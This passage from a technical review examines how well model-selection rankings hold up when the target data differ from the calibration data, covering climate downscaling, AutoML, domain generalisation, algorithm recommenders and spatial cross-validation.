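| Network with domain adaptation | 2.04 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| Same network without it | 2.13 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| QDM | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.85 |
| CDF-t | 2.58 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

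The adapted network had the lowest error in every period for all three pairs, and in this pair its lead grew as the climate warmed. Anyone who chose it based on 2006–2040 would have no regret in 2099. Below it in the ranking, QDM beats CDF-t in the first two periods but loses to it in the last, again for all three pairs. If those were the only two options, a selector that used the first period would have a regret of 0.04 to 0.21°C by the end of the century.

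All of these scores are for years after 2005. Wang and colleagues don't report scores by method for the historical period, so their results show that a ranking can last from a slightly warmer climate to a much warmer one, but not that it carries over from the measured past. They also expect domain adaptation, which makes past and future look alike to the network, to have limits. It can increase the error if the relation between large-scale and local weather changes too much.

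### New climate models and new regions

Perfect-model tests are also easier than real use. In CORDEX-ML-Bench, the coarse predictors are averages of the same output that the methods have to reproduce, so they retain traces of the fine detail and match its weather day by day. Output from a real global model has neither advantage. Rampal and colleagues therefore regard the errors in their tests as likely lower bounds on those in operational use. They have not yet tested whether the rankings stay the same with real global-model output. Earlier work they cite found that methods that looked competitive with one global model can perform substantially worse with another.

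The experiments by Wang and colleagues are more realistic in this respect, because they took the coarse input from a global model and the detailed target from a separate regional model driven by it. They also show that a choice that helps with one pair of models can do harm with another. Applying QDM to the output of the unadapted network reduced the error slightly for one pair, by about 0.02°C in every period, but raised it by 0.9 to 1.0°C for another. Someone who adopted the extra step because it helped with the first pair, and did not check it on the second, would add about fifty times as much error there as the step had removed.

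Some methods do transfer between climate models. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Neural Downscaling of Earth System Model Wind Fields*, trained a network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, and applied it to a climate model it wasn't trained on. After a simple bias correction, the network removed 73% of the average error in wind speed, compared with 63% for the better of two standard methods. That standard method was slightly better for the separate east–west and north–south winds. Yu and colleagues report that the network also generalises to future scenarios without retraining, but a reconstruction of past weather can't confirm the local detail in those scenarios.

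Moving to a new region is a different problem, and these studies provide less evidence about it. CORDEX-ML-Bench covers three regions, but nearly all the teams trained a separate model for each, so its scores do not show how a method chosen in the Alps would perform in New Zealand. Wang and colleagues suggest training a model on a region with plenty of data and adapting it to one without, but leave this for later work. Iotti, Davini and colleagues (2025), in *RainScaleGAN*, designed a rainfall method that needs no terrain data and could in principle run anywhere. They tested it around the Alps and note that using it in other regions would require additional training on local rainfall data. A region with no such data is like an ungauged basin, but these downscaling studies have no equivalent of the held-out regions that hydrologists use to measure the loss in performance.

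The meaning of "perfect model" varies between papers. In the RainScaleGAN paper, Iotti and colleagues use it for restoring detail to artificially coarsened ERA5 rainfall, training on 1940–1998 and testing on 2011–2022. This setup isolates the downscaling step from other errors, but it includes no future climate.

### How much a test on present weather can tell

Benestad (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, argues that tests on present-day climate give no information about how reliable a method will be in a future climate. Machine-learning methods have far more adjustable parameters than traditional statistical ones, so they should be expected to perform better on present weather. One early deep-learning method, for example, was trained on 1980–2005 and tested on 2006–2014. A test on nine years of nearly the same climate can show that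 a method reproduces today's weather, but not whether it can predict how the weather's statistics will change, which is the purpose of a climate projection.

The perfect-model results largely support Benestad on reliability. Methods that did well on 1981–2000 later underestimated the warming, and their past scores didn't indicate by how much. In Florida, a score fell from 42.8 in the past period to 5.1 in the later one.

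Scores on present weather give some information about which downscaling method will do better in a future climate. The rainfall rankings in CORDEX-ML-Bench mostly held, the best overall method stayed at or near the top, and the past winner in Colorado was also the future winner. Present-day scores can therefore be a fair guide to which method is better, even if they are little help in predicting how good it will be. But an automated selector also needs a way to determine when to trust the rankings, and present-day scores alone don't provide one. Researchers had to test the methods on a simulated future to learn that the rainfall rankings mostly held and the temperature rankings did not.

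Benestad prefers methods that downscale the statistics directly. Daily rainfall can be summarised by how often it rains and how much falls on an average wet day, and both are easier to predict than the rain on a given date. This avoids the smoothing that spoils many day-by-day predictions of extremes. But the review contains no new experiment showing that such methods would have ranked higher in a warmer climate, and they also depend on a relation fitted to the past. A method can fail even if it has few parameters. Quantile mapping, among the simplest methods in use, failed in both Florida and Colorado, though Benestad would class it as bias adjustment rather than downscaling proper.

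Benestad does accept networks that imitate a regional climate model, provided that their training includes simulations of the future. This agrees with what Rampal and colleagues found, and it suggests that selection would improve if candidates were scored on a simulated future as well as on the measured past. The choice would then depend on the regional model being right about how local weather will change. Regional models can differ even when they receive the same large-scale conditions, and Benestad notes that newer ones, fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly, produce different results for summer rainfall. Which method ranks first may therefore depend on which regional model is used to score them.

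## AutoML and algorithm recommenders on unfamiliar problems

AutoML software chooses models for any table of data, such as loan applications or sensor readings, whereas hydrologists and climate scientists choose among models built for one subject. It usually trains many models and keeps the one with the best validation score, which is measured on data held back from training. Algorithm recommenders avoid most of that work by using a problem's features to predict which algorithm will suit it.

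### How an AutoML run picks a model

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe Orcetra, a small AutoML program they wrote themselves. Its current version works in four steps:

1. Prepare the table. Orcetra fills gaps in numeric columns with the median and turns categories into whole numbers. It treats the task as classification if the target column holds text or has at most 20 distinct values.
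2. Train a fixed pool of standard models and score each one.
3. Spend the remaining time on variations. Orcetra draws new settings at random, and increasingly often from the family of models that is currently ahead.
4. Combine the best few models into an ensemble, and keep it if it scores higher than the best single model.

Better-known systems vary these steps. FLAML starts with configurations that need little compute. AutoGluon trains a fixed set of strong models and combines their predictions. Auto-sklearn starts its search from settings that worked on earlier datasets, so it is also partly a recommender.

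Many systems score candidate models by cross-validation. The software splits the training rows into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and scores it on the fifth. It repeats this until each part has been the test set once, then averages the five scores.

All five parts come from the same table, so the procedure assumes that the target data resemble the table. If the table holds customers from 2019 to 2023, each part has roughly the same mix of years, and the average estimates accuracy on other customers from those years. Repeating the procedure with new random parts makes this estimate more precise, but no closer to the accuracy on customers from 2026. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) includes this assumption in its definition of the task, which is to predict well on new observations from the process that generated the training data.

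Some work on AutoML strengthens the assumption that test data will resemble training data. *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train-Test Splitting Methods* (2026) warns that a poor train-test split can give deceptively high scores, and proposes swapping rows between the two sets until they are as similar as possible. This should make scores more stable for a familiar target, but it also removes differences that might have shown how a model performs when the data change.

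### The best of many noisy scores

The winner's score tends to be too high even when the target is familiar. Suppose 50 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and the software scores each on 3,600 rows. The standard error σ of each score is then 0.5 percentage points. By a common bound, the best of K such scores exceeds the truth by at most σ√(2 ln K) on average, or about 1.4 points here. The winner could therefore score 91.4% without being more accurate than the rest.

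In practice the effect can be much smaller. Zhang and Zhao logged every candidate's score and measured an optimism of at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the bound predicted. The bound treats the errors as independent, but the software scores all candidates on the same rows. If those rows are easy, all the scores rise together, and the top candidate gains little over the others.

Zhang and Zhao made this measurement while correcting their earlier comparison, in which Orcetra beat both FLAML and AutoGluon on 57.1% of 513 datasets. In that comparison, Orcetra chose its winning model using the test rows and often ran well past its time limit. They then moved the selection to separate validation rows and gave every system the same time and computing power. On the datasets they re-ran, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what one of three equally good systems would get.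 Selecting on the test rows accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the fall, and unequal computing accounted for most of the rest.

A small average can hide bad cases. Schneider and colleagues use "overtuning" to mean that a search's final choice does worse on new data than a configuration that led earlier in the same search. In their re-analysis of seven published collections of tuning runs, about 60% of runs showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the final choice did worse on new data than the first configuration tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved on the starting point, so the shares among all runs could differ.

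Schneider and colleagues also measured selection regret, which is how much worse the chosen configuration performs on new data than the best configuration tried. Using a statistical model, they estimate a regret of about 0.011 for a simple linear classifier tuned automatically for accuracy on 500 rows with one fixed validation set. Repeated cross-validation lowers the regret by about 0.007, and having 5,000 rows lowers it by about 0.010. Both remedies work by reducing noise, so neither is likely to help when the target data differ from the table.

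Noise and shift can also combine when the target contains many cases that are rare in the validation data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. On one dataset of faces, applying the correction at one place in the network gave the highest validation score, but applying it at another gave the highest test score, so the selector picked an inferior model. When the validation data contain only two images of a rare group, a long search may well find a model that classifies both correctly by luck.

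### DomainBed and the missing validation set

In the machine-learning field of domain generalisation, researchers train a model on data from several sources, or domains, and test it on an unfamiliar one. They might train it on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then test it on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noticed that some researchers in this field had not reported how they chose their models' settings. Some of the reported progress could therefore have come from choosing settings using the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for this choice, and built a testbed called DomainBed to compare such rules.

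DomainBed tested nine training methods on seven image datasets. For each method and hidden domain, it tried 20 random settings and chose among them using each of three rules. Running the whole procedure three times required training 45,900 neural networks. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all the training domains.

| Selection rule | Assumption | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Other six |
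|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on held-back images from the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave out each training domain in turn and score on it | All domains come from one larger pool | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Score on images from the test domain | None, but it requires the answers | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Models chosen on the training domains scored about two points lower than models chosen on the test domain. This gap is only a rough measure of regret, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied the test-domain rule only to each network's final state, to limit how much the test labels could influence the choice.

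Leaving out a whole domain imitates the real task most closely, but it gave the worst results. Most of its deficit comes from Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of coloured digits. Without that dataset, it trails the first rule by 0.8 points instead of 3.2. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so hiding one for the final test leaves one for training and one for validation. Two domains provide little evidence about a third, and a hydrologist with gauges in only two regions could have the same problem.

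Colored MNIST is also the dataset in which the relation between image and label changes from one domain to the next (a concept shift), and the choice of selection rule mattered most there. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every domain, scored 51.8% when the software chose its settings on the training domains and 70.2% when it chose them on the test domain. The candidates therefore included networks 18 points better than those selected by the ordinary validation score.

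The rule also affected which method looked best. On the seven-dataset average, invariant risk minimisation came eighth of nine under the first rule and second under the test-domain rule. But the methods scored close together, and none beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) later objected that DomainBed's protocol could still leak information about the test domain, for instance through networks already trained on other images, which would make its "unseen" domains more familiar than they appeared.

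### Tables from another time or place

AutoML mostly handles tabular data, but *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that the great majority of research on shifted data concerns images and text. One exception is TableShift, a collection of 15 real classification tasks in which the test data come from, for example, a different region or income group than the training data.

Testing on later data can change how models rank. *TabReD* (2024) compared four models on the same datasets, splitting the rows once at random and once by date, and the two splits produced different rankings. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did relatively better on the random split, possibly because it put rows from the same period in both training and test data and the trees benefited from the overlap. This could affect AutoML, because Zhang and Zhao report that Orcetra, FLAML and AutoGluon nearly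 always select such trees. A system that scores its candidates on random parts of the table may overrate them for use on next year's data.

Validating on the most recent rows is an obvious remedy, but how the rows are split matters. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of choosing validation rows when the test data come from a later period. A specially designed split by date did about as well as a random one and gave more stable results from run to run. Spatial cross-validation applies the same idea to geography by dividing the data by place.

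How far the target lies from the training data probably matters more than how the software divides them. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tuned 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using only the original data. They then tested them at three distances:

- familiar data, from a random division of the rows;
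- a soft shift, with target data that lean towards one end of the range but still overlap the training data;
- a hard shift, with target data outside the training range or from a new regime, such as concrete older than any tested specimen or an engine fault absent from the training data.

Improvements on the validation data predicted improvements at the target for familiar data and under a soft shift. Under a hard shift, the rank correlation between the two was 0.04, so the validation score was no guide. The choices still had large effects. When Lawal and colleagues used the validation data to choose a Gaussian process's kernel, the function that sets how strongly the model links nearby points, the share of true values inside the predicted ranges changed by up to 0.47, in either direction. The study judged methods by these ranges rather than by accuracy, for which the correlation might be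 higher.

None of these studies ran a complete AutoML system on one population and measured its regret on another. They show that the scores such a system uses can be misleading, which is weaker evidence than measured regret.

### When the ranking survives

There is also good evidence for choosing models by validation score. Researchers have often found that models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, describe it as widely observed across settings and datasets. If the pattern held everywhere, choosing this way would be safe.

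Suppose that, when each candidate's score at the target is plotted against its score in the calibration region, every point lies within e of a rising line. The chosen model has the highest calibration score, so its predicted target score is at least as high as any rival's. A rival can do better only if it lies above the line or the chosen model lies below it. Each deviation is at most e, so the selection regret is at most 2e. The transfer loss has no such limit. If a calibration score of 90% corresponds to a target score of 60% on the line, the selector may well have chosen correctly, but its user still gets a model that is wrong about four times in ten.

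Tabular foundation models, the newest models for tables, mostly follow the pattern. They are networks pretrained on a huge number of tables. Each reads a new table's training rows as examples and predicts the remaining rows without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift datasets. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ROC-AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift, and models that did better on familiar data generally did better on shifted data too.

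The exception was HELOC, a dataset about repaying home-equity credit. All the models scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on familiar data. The two that did best after the shift, TabICL and TabICLv2, had ranked near the middle before it, so a selector would not have chosen them. But the familiar test set had only 278 rows, which gives each score a sampling error of around 0.03, nearly as wide as the whole range. The order before the shift may have been largely chance, so this case does not show that the shift reversed a real ranking.

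Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets in which models that scored higher on familiar data scored lower on shifted data. They point out that in such cases, researchers who choose models by their scores on familiar data will miss the ones that do best on shifted data, and may never discover the pattern.

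A misleading cue is one cause of these failures. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one machine, which leaves a small mark on each image, and three classifiers rely on that mark to different degrees.

| | Original hospital | Another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the mark | 88% | 85% |
| Uses it a little | 90% | 80% |
| Relies on it heavily | 92% | 70% |

The selector picks the classifier that relies heavily on the mark, and that classifier's accuracy drops by 22 points at the new hospital. Seven of those points are transfer loss and 15 are selection regret. Testing more candidates at the original hospital would make the choice worse if some of them relied on the mark even more.

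Sanyal and colleagues identify a less obvious cause, the combination of wrong labels and nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer. A flexible model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to these features. This may do little harm while the features stay in their usual range, but a great deal once they change. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error in a linear classifier and showed that accuracy on familiar and shifted data can then move in opposite directions.

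So it is reasonable to expect accuracy on the line under moderate shifts, and the river models in EvoBench fit this pattern, with a correlation of 0.75 between their gauged and ungauged rankings. But the pattern is empirical and has known exceptions. A validation score cannot show whether the next target is an exception, since the X-ray classifiers' scores at the original hospital would be the same whether or not the new hospital was one.

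### Recommending an algorithm from a problem's features

A recommender tries to do better by learning from many earlier problems. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) applies this idea to distribution shift. It describes a dataset by its size and the kind of shift it contains, then predicts which training method will work best. It found useful patterns in partly artificial data, but it requires known attributes for each example, and the paper leaves testing on real-world tasks to future work.

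Most of the evidence comes from black-box optimisation, the search for the input that gives the lowest value when nobody has a formula for the problem. For example, an engineer might look for the robot movement that uses the least energy by simulating one movement at a time. Dozens of algorithms can do this, and the best one depends on the problem.

*A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recommender usually works. The recommender evaluates a sample of inputs and summarises the results as landscape features, a name that comes from picturing the values as heights on a map. These features include how lopsided the distribution of values is and whether the good points lie close together. A model trained on earlier problems then uses the features to predict how each algorithm will perform.

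The standard baseline for a recommender is the single best solver, the algorithm with the best average result on the training problems. Using that solver everywhere requires no features or recommender, so a recommender that cannot beat it adds nothing, however accurate its predictions look. The recommender must also improve results enough to make up for the evaluations it used on the sample.

### Four sets of problems

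*Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recommenders carry over to practical problems. The researchers used two standard academic collections, BBOB with 24 mathematical functions and CEC with 47, each in several variants, and two practical sets, one of 400 robot movements and one of 400 drone flight paths. They ran eight optimisation algorithms ten times on every problem, in versions with 6 to 30 dimensions, or adjustable numbers.

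An algorithm's score on each problem runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The recommender was a random forest that predicted the scores of all eight algorithms and picked the one with the lowest. Cenikj and colleagues rated it by 1 minus the selection regret, which is the gap between the scores of its pick and the best algorithm. The "dummy" baseline predicted each algorithm's average score on the training problems, so it always picked the single best solver.

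They trained the forest on one set at a time and tested it on all four. On six-dimensional problems, it mostly did no better than the baseline on sets it hadn't been trained on. The table lists the exceptions they report.

| Dimensions | Where the forest beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| 6 | CEC to drones, clearly; robots or drones to BBOB and CEC, marginally |
| 12 | CEC to drones; BBOB to drones with unscaled features |
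| 18 | CEC to drones; robots to BBOB and CEC; BBOB to drones with unscaled features from a smaller sample |
| 24 and 30 | Robots to other sets, by about 0.1 to 0.2; BBOB to robots, slightly |

The largest gain, up to 0.8, came from training on CEC and testing on the six-dimensional drone problems. Since no rating can exceed 1, the baseline must have scored 0.2 or less in that case. The algorithm that did best on CEC was evidently a terrible choice for the drone problems, and almost any other would have done better. The gain fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 when Cenikj and colleagues rescaled the features, which usually makes them more comparable between sets. They suggest that the rescaling removed useful information. Because the gain depended so much on this step, a user could not have relied on the transfer without first checking it on drone problems.

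The forest's picks help explain why it so often matched the baseline. After training on six-dimensional BBOB problems, it chose one algorithm, EBOwithCMAR, 90% of the time. After training on the drone problems, it chose another, APGSK-IMODE, 96% of the time. It had mostly learned to pick the algorithm that did best on its training set, which the baseline does without using any features.

One problem set's favourite can perform poorly on another. On the six-dimensional robot problems, APGSK-IMODE had the best average score, 0.18, and the next-best algorithm scored 0.48. Using BBOB's favourite there would therefore have given an average score at least 0.30 worse. The drone set's favourite would have been the right choice, but only because APGSK-IMODE happens to be the favourite on both sets. On the 12-dimensional robot problems, APGSK-IMODE's score worsened by 0.44 and EBOwithCMAR performed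 best.

Similar features did not guarantee a gain either. The features of BBOB and CEC overlapped more than those of any other pair of sets, but training on one brought no reported improvement on the other. Both sets also tend to favour the same algorithm, which makes the baseline hard to beat. The features of the academic and practical sets hardly overlapped, especially in 30 dimensions.

When Cenikj and colleagues pooled all four sets, so that training and test problems could come from any of them, the forest beat the baseline in every version. They conclude that recommenders need more varied training problems. That is plausible, but pooling also made the task easier. The sets differ in their features and their favourite algorithms, so a forest could improve just by identifying which set a problem came from and recommending that set's favourite. This would help someone with more robot or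 drone problems of the same type, but not someone with problems from a fifth set, which the experiment did not include.

### Features that give away the answer

An earlier experiment shows how well a recommender can do just by recognizing functions from its training data. Petelin and Cenikj (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, trained recommenders to rank five algorithms on the 24 BBOB functions, each in 15 variants that shift or otherwise alter the original. They compared a commonly used test, on new variants of functions that are also in the training data, with a harder one that leaves every variant of the test function out of training. For each recommender, they measured the share of algorithm pairs it put in the wrong order.

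| What the recommender uses | Pairs in the wrong order, new variants of known functions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, it guesses at random | about 50% |
| The average rank of each algorithm | about 30% |
| Arbitrary statistics of the sampled values | about 13% |
| 85 standard landscape features | about 10% |
| Only the name of the function | about 5% |

The function's name was more useful for choosing an algorithm than all 85 features, even though it doesn't describe the landscape. This is because variants of one function suit the same algorithms, so a recommender that recognises the function can choose an algorithm that suited its other variants. On unseen functions, the advantage disappeared, and every recommender except the random one did about equally well, including the one that used only average ranks. The random numbers used to identify river basins failed in the same way.

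*Benchmarking that Matters* (2025) adds that BBOB's designers never meant it for training recommenders, and that industrial problems are unlikely to follow the same distribution. Good results on new BBOB variants are therefore weak evidence of how well a recommender will do on a factory's problem, for which no stored answer exists.

### The Rubber Ruler Test

Poor results on an unseen function can have several causes, because the features, the difficulty and the best algorithm all change together. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) designed a test that changes only the features in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. Shortcut learning means relying on information that helps prediction in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

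Their test uses the fact that some optimisation algorithms only compare values. If such an algorithm has tried three designs that cost 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars, it uses only their order. Recording the costs as logarithms, 1, 2 and 3, leaves the order unchanged, so the algorithm tries exactly the same designs next. But the landscape features do change, because the three costs are now evenly spaced. The test works like this:

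1. Train a model on the original problems to predict how the algorithms will perform.
2. Stretch and squeeze the values of each test problem at random without changing their order, as if measuring the heights with a rubber ruler.
3. Run the algorithms again on the stretched problems.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the results before and after stretching.

Tanaka and colleagues applied it to BIPOP CMA-ES and Adaptive Nelder–Mead, two algorithms that only compare objective values, on ten-dimensional BBOB problems. They trained the model on 2,400 variants of the 24 functions to predict the probability that BIPOP CMA-ES would beat Adaptive Nelder–Mead, and tested it on 240 other variants. R² has the same formula as NSE.

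| Features given to the model | R², original test problems | R², stretched test problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, computed from the values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only the 36 that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All 59, computed from ranks | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Value-based and rank-based together | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Stretching did not change the measured comparison between the two algorithms on any of the 240 problems, so the correct predictions also stayed the same. The drop from 0.85 to 0.23 can therefore only come from the model's use of features that the algorithms ignore. With an ordinary change of dataset, the problems might instead have become harder to predict. Tanaka and colleagues had already rescaled all the values to run from 0 to 1, a common precaution, but this did not prevent the shortcut. Four further random stretchings gave even lower scores, between −0.04 and 0.13, and two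 other types of model showed a similar drop.

Rank-based features replace each value with its position in the order, so stretching the values does not affect them. They came last of the three full feature sets on the original test problems, because those problems were new variants of the same 24 functions. The exact spacing of the values probably helps a model recognise the function, and, as in Petelin and Cenikj's experiment, recognising the function improves results on that kind of test. Ranks discard the spacing and so lose this advantage, which an ordinary test does not distinguish from skill.

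A developer choosing a feature set by its original score would pick the value-based features, alone or together with the ranks. With the value-based features alone, R² drops by 0.62 on the stretched problems. Of that drop, 0.19 is transfer loss, because even the best feature set reaches only 0.66 there, and the other 0.43 is selection regret. Adding the ranks doesn't protect the model, because nothing in the training data penalises it for using the value-based features.

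Adding stretched copies of the training problems does penalise it. In a follow-up with other kinds of stretching, this raised the score of the value-based features from 0.24 to 0.58, and the score of both feature sets together from 0.26 to 0.69. It also lowered their scores on the original problems by about 0.1, so a developer who looked only at the original problems would have rejected the improvement.

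Algorithm selection worsened less than might be expected from the drop in R². Tanaka and colleagues also built a recommender that chose among six algorithms and measured how often its result beat that of the single best solver, counting ties as half.

| | Original problems | Stretched problems |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based features | 70% | 60% |
| Rank-based features | 65% | 62% |
| Perfect prediction | 76% | 75% |

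Both recommenders still beat the single best solver more often than not, though the rank-based recommender's lead on the stretched problems is small enough to be due to chance. Some of the six algorithms use the values themselves, so stretching the problems changed their performance. Shortcuts therefore don't account for all of the recommenders' losses here.

Rank-based features are also the wrong choice for algorithms that depend on the values themselves. For one pair of such algorithms, the R² with rank-based features fell from 0.63 to −0.95. The features have to match the information the algorithms use, and a developer can identify that information from how the algorithms operate but not from an ordinary test score.

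Even the sturdier features did not help with new functions. When Tanaka and colleagues left each of the 24 functions out of training in turn, R² was negative in all 36 combinations of features, training data and algorithms, with medians between −0.94 and −0.16, so the predictions were worse than using one average value for every problem. These scores measure the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the resulting choices, but they give someone with an unfamiliar function no reason to prefer the recommender to the single best solver.

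## Tests and warnings that could reveal the failure

Several checks might reveal that a target is unfamiliar, which a validation score from familiar data can't do. Some change how software scores the candidate models before it chooses one. Others compare the target's inputs with the calibration data before anyone uses the chosen model, or estimate the model's accuracy once it is running.

### Holding out whole regions

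Spatial cross-validation divides the calibration data by place instead of at random. The software trains on all regions but one, tests on the region it left out, and repeats this for every region. The ungauged-region test for river models works the same way.

Suppose six forest plots lie along a road, two in each of three valleys. They hold 100 and 104 tonnes of biomass per hectare in the first valley, 200 and 204 in the second, and 300 and 304 in the third. One candidate model predicts the same biomass as the nearest measured plot. The other uses a rainfall formula that is off by about 20 tonnes per hectare everywhere.

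| Average error, tonnes per hectare | Leaving out one plot at a time | Leaving out one valley at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest plot | 4 | 97 |
| Rainfall formula | 20 | 20 |

A selector that leaves out single plots picks copying, and one that leaves out whole valleys picks the formula. Copying is better for filling gaps within these three valleys, but the formula is better for mapping a fourth.

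Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found a similar contrast in real data. They trained a random forest to predict biomass from satellite and environmental data, using measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa combined into about 60,000 squares one kilometre across. Its R² was 0.53 with random splits, but fell to 0.14 when they held out one of 44 geographical clusters at a time. The error was then 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 from predicting the average everywhere.

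They also removed all the training squares within a set distance of each test square, and when that distance exceeded 100 km, the R² was practically zero. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one given 36 satellite and environmental variables. Those variables probably served mainly to identify the location, much as random numbers identified river basins in the LSTM experiment.

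Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that holding out whole regions tests a model only on places far from any measurement, while a map's accuracy is its average over the whole map, including the many places close to a measurement. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. When the training points were spread over the whole area, random splits estimated that error almost correctly. When the points were clustered, random splits underestimated it. Holding out whole regions overestimated the error in both cases.

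The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The African plots were clustered, and Wadoux and colleagues also found that random splits overestimate accuracy for clustered data. They recommend a probability sample, for which researchers pick new measurement sites at random from the whole map. This gives an unbiased estimate however similar neighbouring places are. But it requires measurements throughout the target area, which would then no longer be unfamiliar.

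Later work settled much of the dispute by matching the split to the intended use. In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns, including one with all the training points outside the target region. They tested a method that chooses folds so that the distances between test and training points resemble those between the map's locations and the measurements. The folds resemble random splits if most of the map lies within 5 km of a measurement, and whole regions if most of it lies 200 km away.

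This method gave reliable estimates for every pattern except the separate region. There, both the method and the ordinary spatial split underestimated the error, because no split of the training data could reproduce conditions missing from it. Perfect-model experiments can simulate the missing conditions for a target in a future climate, and the Rubber Ruler Test creates altered problems for algorithm recommenders.

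All three studies checked whether a model's estimated accuracy was right, but none checked whether the split would lead a selector to the best of several models. Underestimating every candidate's accuracy equally doesn't affect the choice, but favouring models that copy nearby measurements harms it when the target is far away. Holding out regions can catch that mistake, but it requires measurements from several regions and some idea of where the model will be used. Linnenbrink and colleagues also advise keeping a separate test set, because the score used to choose a model tends to overstate its accuracy.

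### Measuring how unfamiliar a place is

Once a selector has chosen a model, its user can check which parts of the target resemble the training data. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, proposed drawing an "area of applicability", the area where the model's cross-validation error should hold on average. Their method calculates a dissimilarity index for each new place:

1. Put all the inputs on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
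2. Multiply each input by its importance in the chosen model.
3. Treat the inputs as coordinates and measure the distance d from the new place to the nearest training point.
4. Divide d by the average distance between training points.

An index of 0 means that a training point had identical inputs. In one example from the paper, a place is 2.46 units from its nearest training point, while training points are 2.29 units apart on average, so its index is 1.07.

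To choose a distance threshold, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the same index for each training point, ignoring other points in its cross-validation fold. They first set the threshold at the value that 95% of the training points stay below. In 972 simulated mapping tasks, the average error for predictions within the threshold almost exactly matched the cross-validation error, and errors beyond it were considerably larger.

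The published version of *Predicting into unknown space* instead uses the highest index among the training points after removing outliers. *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models, gives this threshold as the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range. If the middle half of the training values runs from 0.10 to 0.30, the threshold is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.60, and a place with an index of 1.07 lies outside.

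In one simulated map of Europe, the cross-validation error was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The true error was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. Another simulation, with clustered training points, helps explain the disagreement over random and spatial splits. The random split gave an error of 0.021, and the true error was 0.024 inside the smaller area that corresponded to that split. The spatial split gave 0.039, and the true error was 0.043 inside its larger area. Both estimates were nearly right for their own areas, and the random split misleads only if someone applies its score to the whole map.

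The method needs only the target's inputs, the training data and the importance of each input, not measurements at the target. It can catch new conditions and unusual combinations of familiar ones, such as a basin that is both steeper and drier than any in the training data. But the simulated outcomes depended closely on the inputs, and Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track the error less well where the inputs explain less. A high index shows that the training data provide little support for a prediction, but it doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

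The index uses only the nearest training point, so one odd measurement can make a whole region look familiar. To expose such cases, *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold distance.

The index has another weakness when software has chosen the model. The importance weights come from that model, so if it does not use snow cover, snow cover gets a weight of zero, and the index would stay the same even if all the snow disappeared. One of the rejected candidates may also be better suited to a place outside the area of applicability, but the index does not identify which one.

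### Why agreement can mislead

In the simulated map of Europe, the dissimilarity index tracked the true errors much better than the spread between the predictions of a random forest's trees. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the errors, while the spread did not match their pattern. Many users would look first at the spread between several models' predictions, which is a more familiar warning sign and is easy to get from a random forest because it contains hundreds of trees.

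The spread between the trees' predictions fails as a warning because of how trees extrapolate. Suppose the hottest day in the training data reached 32°C. Every tree groups all hotter days with its hottest training days. If nothing else differs, each tree makes the same prediction for a day of 45°C as for one of 33°C, so the spread is the same too. The forest's predictions appear equally certain on both days, although it has no training data anywhere near 45°C.

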